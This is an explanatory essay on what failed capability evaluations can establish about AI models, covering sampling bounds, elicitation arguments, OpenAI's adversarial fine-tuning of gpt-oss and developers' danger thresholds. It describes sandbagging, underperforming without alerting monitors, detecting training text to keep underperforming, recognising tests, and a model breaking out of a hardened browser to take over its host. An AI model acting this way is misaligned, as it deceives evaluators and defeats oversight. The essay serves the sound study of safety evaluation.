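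Repeating tasks can make a test look larger than it is. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of 30 tasks, the test records 300 failures. But if the model either always or never solves any given task, those failures are no more informative about the rest of the collection than one attempt at each of the 30 tasks would be.

The bound also applies only to the conditions the testers sampled from. Suppose they ran all 300 tasks in a basic harness, in which the model never succeeds. After release, 1% of users build a better harness, in which it succeeds half the time. A million uses will then include about 5,000 successes. Even if the testers had recorded 3 million failures in the basic harness, lowering their bound to one in a million, there would still be about 5,000 successes.

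### One test for many groups of users

Testers could respond by sampling from every kind of use they expect. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, worked out how many samples this takes. They define a capability, relative to a family of tasks, as any quantity that depends only on the distribution of the model's responses to those tasks, such as its average error on each task or the highest of those averages.

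In one part of the paper, the tasks are *m* "environments", each with its own mix of questions, such as those that nurses ask. The testers want to estimate the model's average error in every environment, with a probability of at most δ that any of the estimates is off by more than ε.

If the environments have nothing in common, the number of samples can't be much smaller than *m*/ε². To prove this, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski imagine that each environment is a single question where the model's error rate is either slightly above or slightly below one half. Finding out which takes about 1/ε² attempts, and the result for one question doesn't help with the others. Testers who want to know only the worst error rate need just as many samples, because any of the environments might be the worst.

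If the environments overlap, one question can count towards several of them. The testers draw all their questions from a single mixture *q* and weight each result by *p*ᵢ(*z*)/*q*(*z*), where *p*ᵢ(*z*) is how common question *z* is in environment *i*. A question that is three times as common among nurses as in the test then counts three times in the estimate for nurses. Large weights make an estimate noisy, so the cost depends on how large they have to be. The measure of this is

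*V* = the smallest value, over all mixtures *q*, of the largest Σ *q*(*z*) × (*p*ᵢ(*z*)/*q*(*z*) − 1)² for any environment *i*,

and the number of samples needed is at most in proportion to

(1 + *V*) × log(*m*/δ) / ε².

If all the environments are identical, the testers can use their mix of questions as *q*. Every weight is then 1, so *V* is 0. If no two environments share a question, the best test takes an equal share of its questions from each. Every question is then *m* times as common in its own environment as in the test, so *V* is *m* − 1. The table gives 1 + *V*, the factor by which the number of samples grows, for these two cases and one in between.

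| Overlap | 20 environments | 100 environments |
|---|---|---|
| All identical | 1 | 1 |
| Half of each environment's questions come from a pool they all share | 7.5 | 30 |
| No questions in common | 20 | 100 |

The logarithmic term adds less for each extra environment, and Wu, Sima and Szpankowski prove that testers can't always avoid it. They also prove that the dependence on *V* is unavoidable, but only for tests in which no environment puts far more weight on very rare questions than the test does. With a further step, the method can cover infinitely many environments if each closely resembles one on a finite list.

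These guarantees hold for any model because they depend only on random sampling. But they assume that the testers know every environment in advance. That is reasonable for nurses, whose questions a hospital could collect, but nobody has a list of the prompts that a future attacker will think of. The guarantees also concern averages, and a tester who knows an error rate to within one percentage point can't tell an event that happens once in 1,000 uses from one that never happens.

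### Claims that allow no exceptions

"This model never reveals how to make a nerve agent" is a claim about every input, so one exception makes it false. Without assumptions about the model, no finite number of tests can establish such a claim, because another model could behave identically on every tested input and differently on the others. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski show that testing only fairly simple systems doesn't solve the problem.

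They consider Boolean circuits, which are networks of elementary logic gates, that take *n* binary digits and output 0 or 1. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs. Let an output of 1 mean that something has gone wrong, and suppose a tester wants to know how many inputs produce a 1, give or take *M*. The theorem states that no method limited to *T* queries can do this reliably for all such circuits if

*T* × (2*M* + 1) ≤ 2ⁿ / 4.

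The proof compares two circuits:

1. One circuit always outputs 0. The other outputs 1 on a block of 2*M* + 1 consecutive inputs, at a random place, and 0 everywhere else.
2. The chance that any of the *T* queries lands in the block is at most *T*(2*M* + 1)/2ⁿ, which is a quarter or less. At least three times in four, then, the tester sees nothing but zeros from either circuit.
3. Whatever number she reports after seeing only zeros, it is wrong by more than *M* for one of the two circuits. If each is equally likely, she is wrong at least 3/4 × 1/2, or 3/8, of the time.

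The second circuit needs few gates because it only has to check whether the input lies between two numbers. A 40-bit input has about 1.1 trillion possible values. A million queries with no bad outputs couldn't reliably distinguish a perfect circuit from one with about 275,000 bad inputs.

This is consistent with the 3/*n* rule. If a million random queries produce no bad outputs, then at most about three in a million random inputs lead to one. That may be good enough for somebody who draws inputs at random. But an attacker who has learnt where the block is gets a bad output every time, much as anyone with the password can unlock a password-locked model.

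The theorem describes the worst case and doesn't show that trained models have hidden blocks of this kind. It doesn't yet cover neural networks, though Wu, Sima and Szpankowski expect similar results for them. It also assumes that testers see only outputs and can't look inside the model or change it. Fine-tuning probes and studies of internal activity don't meet that assumption, so the theorem doesn't rule out stronger claims based on them.

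Testers get a guarantee back if they can justify an assumption that links tested inputs to untested ones. Wu, Sima and Szpankowski give the example of parity functions, which check whether the number of 1s among certain digits is odd or even. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs. So if testers know that a system computes some parity function, each random question has a 50% chance of exposing the wrong one, and a system that computes the wrong one has about one chance in a million of answering 20 questions correctly.

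Something similar may hold for a real model that applies one general method to every sum. But the answers alone don't show that it uses one method, and it could have memorised exceptions. The testers would need evidence about how the model works, or a reason based on its training, before relying on the link.

### When failure under pressure is a bound

Developers rarely have a mathematical proof that a model cannot do something, so they need an argument that their tests were hard enough. Clymer lays out such an argument in Redwood Research's essay on elicitation. He says a capability evaluation should produce an upper bound on how much harm a model will do in a particular use. The developer chooses a measure of harm, builds a safer task that resembles the dangerous one, gets the best performance it can on the safer task, and uses the result to estimate how much harm the model could do on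 the dangerous task.

At the third step, the developer replaces somebody or something it can't test with a stand-in that is at least as dangerous. Clymer distinguishes two uses of this idea. In *human-bounding* elicitation, a team of testers stands in for people who might prompt, scaffold or fine-tune the model to cause harm. In *generalization-bounding* elicitation, a version of the model that the developer has pushed towards its best performance stands in for the model on inputs that the tests didn't contain.

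For generalization-bounding elicitation, Clymer gives two arguments. The first supports simply prompting a helpful-only model:

1. The developer has listed the plausible ways in which the model might underperform on the test, such as sandbagging, reluctance to do harm, or imitating what a person would write.
2. Helpful-only training has removed most of these habits, because they would have appeared during that training too.
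3. The remaining ones are unlikely.

The second supports fine-tuning on the dangerous task:

1. If the model would underperform on the test tasks, it would probably do so on the training tasks as well.
2. The training signal penalises underperformance.
3. Training removes what the signal penalises.

If all the premises in either list hold, a low score is good evidence that the model won't do better in use. The developer still has to show that the safer task resembles the real one closely enough. Each list is only as strong as its weakest premise, and some of the premises are quite weak.

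The argument in the first list depends mostly on its last premise. Clymer thought that models at the time weren't capable of targeted sandbagging. He suggested that developers could also look for scores that fall below the trend from earlier models, or for a model that fails easy tasks while passing hard ones. Since then, OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra can underperform when instructed to without alerting monitors, so developers can no longer assume that a leading model lacks this skill.

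The first premise of the fine-tuning argument may fail when there are few tasks. Suppose a developer has ten dangerous tasks and randomly assigns five to training and five to testing. If the model underperforms on only one of the ten, there is a 50% chance that this task is in the test half and is never used in training. If there are 100 tasks, and four are of the kind on which the model underperforms, the chance that all four are in the test half is about 6%. Larger and more varied collections therefore help, but dangerous tasks are expensive to build, and the most worrying kind may have only one example.

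The developer could make the training tasks very similar to the test tasks, but this might teach the model the skill. For an upper bound, this is the safer error, because it makes the model look more dangerous than it was before this training. But it could lead the developer to withhold a harmless model.

The premise can fail even when the tasks are identical. Clymer cites Fabien Roger's suggestion that a model might detect when it didn't write the text it is being trained on. It could then reproduce good demonstrations in training and go back to underperforming when it writes its own answers. To prevent this, Roger proposes inserting human text into the model's answers at irregular points, so that the model can't predict whose words come next.

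The second premise fails if the demonstrators are worse at the task than the model, as they were in one of Greenblatt and colleagues' experiments. Clymer points out that people can compensate by taking longer, and might spend a week on an answer that a model produces in five minutes. But the model's best strategy may be one that no person would use. On RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as the human experts did, and an agent trained to work like an expert might do worse. Reinforcement learning may also miss the best strategy if there are very many to search.

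The third premise is the easiest to believe for sandbagging in general, since "don't underperform" is simple to learn. It is less convincing for rare lapses. If a model underperforms on one training task in 1,000, correcting it hardly changes the average loss, so training puts little pressure on the model to stop. Developers can test the premise on model organisms, but Clymer notes that these tests can't show whether elicitation reaches abilities that nobody has managed to bring out.

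He limits both arguments to uses where the model and its surroundings stay fixed, so the developer has to make them again when scaffolds or training methods improve.

### A developer attacks its own model

OpenAI tried human-bounding elicitation on a large scale in August 2025, before publishing the weights of its gpt-oss models. Developers had usually judged such releases by how often the model refused dangerous requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues object in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) that this tests only the released version, which attackers can change. They therefore fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

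They imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good software for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect training data and a computing budget of over a million dollars. This attacker couldn't train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. The researchers used the same training system that OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models, in two stages:

- **Removing refusals.** They rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its scores on general science questions.
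- **Adding skill.** For biology, they trained the model to use a web browser on a mixture of public and private datasets. These included laboratory protocols into which another OpenAI model, o3, had inserted mistakes for gpt-oss to find. For cybersecurity, they trained it in a command-line environment on 264 capture-the-flag challenges and kept professional-level challenges for the final test.

They compared the results with o3's, which OpenAI had judged to be below its "High" level of danger in both fields. In biology, a model at the "High" level could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

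Fine-tuning made a large difference in biology. On long-form questions about the stages of making a biological weapon, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the human experts' baseline of 20%. The fine-tuned version was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in protocols. It scored one point higher than o3 on one of the researchers' four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, it did about as well as o3 on average.

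In cybersecurity, fine-tuning raised the score on professional challenges by less than the margin of error, and the score stayed below o3's. None of the models completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints from the researchers. The model had not refused tasks before fine-tuning, so there were no refusals for the training to remove. Browsing helped the fine-tuned model make progress on only 4% of tasks. Many of its failures came from general weaknesses, such as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a good approach too early. Training on a stronger model's successful attempts also didn't help. The researchers estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. That many attempts might be practical against a copy of some software but would be conspicuous on a live system.

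OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed this work and concluded that the model didn't reach High in either field, even after robust fine-tuning. OpenAI then released the model. The decision also relied on a comparison with other open models, at least one of which already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues hadn't fine-tuned those other models, so the comparison probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already do.

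As human-bounding elicitation, this is strong evidence, because few attackers could match OpenAI's training system. The zero on the long-form biology questions shows how misleading a test of the released version would have been. The five simulated attacks show more about what can be inferred from failures. If they had been a random sample, five failures would leave an upper bound of 45% on the share of such networks that the model could attack. But four of the five were easy, and if harder networks demand every skill that easy ones do, failure on the easy ones is evidence about nearly all the others. That assumption links tested cases to untested ones, as parity does in the theorem. It is plausible here, though the success with hints shows that what the model lacks may sometimes be small.

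Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have reached the worst case. Their training datasets were fairly small and contained no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software, and their scaffolds were simple. They also didn't put back the documents on hazardous subjects that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data, although a comparison with a similar model suggested that the filtering made little difference. They warn against judging each release only by what it adds, because a series of open models, each barely better than the one before, could reach a dangerous level without any single release looking important.

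### "Cannot rule out" and "falls short"

By 2026, leading models had come close enough to developers' thresholds that the wording of a conclusion mattered. On 7 August, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, then unreleased. Critical is the level above High. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems, or if, given only a general goal, it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets.

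This wording puts the burden of proof on the claim of inability. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a High model needs adequate safeguards before release, and a Critical one needs them during development too. OpenAI hadn't shown that Astra was Critical, but it acted as though the model might be and paused internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules. Waiting for proof would have left the model without that protection while the tests continued.

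The proof came 25 days later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 more recent ones. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. Working with experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and took over the machine running it. These few verified successes were enough for OpenAI to conclude that Astra met the Critical threshold.

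Anthropic's "CB-1" threshold for biological and chemical weapons concerns help for people with basic technical training who want to make a known weapon. "CB-2" concerns new weapons, and a model reaches it if it can functionally replace the rare experts whose skill is the main obstacle to making one. Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion, because that model differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2.

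This argument rests on an ability the model lacks. Making a new weapon takes good judgement about which ideas will work, and the model's judgement is poor, so it can't replace the expert. Like the assumption about easy networks, this argument can support conclusions that counting failures can't. It fails if somebody can supply the judgement another way, perhaps by having a competent scientist discard the model's bad ideas.

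The evidence for Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, shows how hard such a judgment can be. thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which 32 people worked with the model on two scenarios, one involving viruses that infect bacteria and the other rare earths. Of these participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Opus 5.5. But no report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and Anthropic found that the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't reached CB-2.

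thezvi agrees with that decision but objects that Anthropic doesn't specify what result would have changed it. The objection seems right. If no possible score would count as crossing the threshold, a score below it is weak support for inability. An outside review of the Mythos 5.1 decision by MCNAIR draws attention to Anthropic's dependence on tests that need a lot of human labour. It found no new automated test for CB-2 after May 2026.

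The threshold can also change. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' policies, records that Anthropic reworded CB-2 in 2026. The earlier version concerned help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, while the new one requires a model to substitute for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording looks harder to satisfy. A reader comparing "not reached" findings across versions should therefore check which definition each finding used.

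### Room for error

None of these judgements establishes how much better the model might do under conditions nobody tried. A developer can allow for this with a safety margin, by acting while measured performance is still some way below the dangerous level. Clymer accepts imperfect elicitation if the margin is large enough to cover the shortfall.

The margin has to cover progress between tests too. Suppose, hypothetically, that a score of 60% on some test would be dangerous. The developer thinks its testers may have missed up to 10 points. Better scaffolds add 3 points a month, the developer repeats the test every four months, and it needs a month to respond to a bad result. It should then act at

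60 − [10 + 3 × (4 + 1)] = 35%.

Testing every month would raise that figure to 44%, so frequent tests let a developer use a smaller margin. Neither number is safe to use if progress comes in jumps. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) acknowledges that its case about misalignment is limited, partly because relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale and models might have stronger covert capabilities than the company believes.

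An estimate just below a threshold, with a range that extends well above it, can't support a confident claim that the threshold hasn't been crossed. Anthropic's assessment of Opus 5.5 considered whether AI had doubled the pace of the company's research and development, and found no sustained doubling. In November, thezvi reported that METR had put the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times, and possibly as much as three. METR's figure was for a different internal model, but one that thezvi considers reasonably close to Mythos 5.2.

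The allowance for missed performance is harder to set than the allowance for progress. A developer can look at how much scores rose in the past when elicitation improved, but those gains vary enormously. If the allowance were large enough to cover Claude Opus 4.6's 97-point gain on one game, developers would have to treat nearly every model as dangerous. They could instead make their safeguards stricter, as Anthropic did for Opus 5.5 when it temporarily set its cyber protections to block more than it ultimately intends. Stricter safeguards also block some harmless requests from ordinary users.

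A margin is also little use if the test left out a condition that users will certainly have. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi worries that tests run at a fixed computing budget go out of date once the model is available with a larger one. EU law reserves its strictest duties for general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, yet a smaller model that reasons for longer may match a larger one. He proposes that developers declare the largest reasoning budget they allow and test for dangerous capabilities at that budget. The EU could add both requirements as technical annexes to its code of practice for general-purpose AI. This would close one known gap in testing models that run on a company's servers. For open models, whose users set their own budgets, he asks only for disclosure in the model's documentation.

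Tests need to vary to be worth repeating. If a developer runs the same prompts in the same harness each quarter, a tenth result with no sign of the capability adds little to the first nine. Even varied tests give weaker evidence if the model recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion that it was being tested more often than earlier Claude models did, and that Anthropic also relies on outside testers, monitoring during training and study of the model's internals.

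A developer can learn most from a new elicitation method by trying it on old models as well as new ones. If a model scored 20% last year and scores 45% today with the same weights, last year's margin should have been at least 25 points. A record of such corrections would give the developer some evidence for setting the next margin, although it would cover only the methods invented by then.
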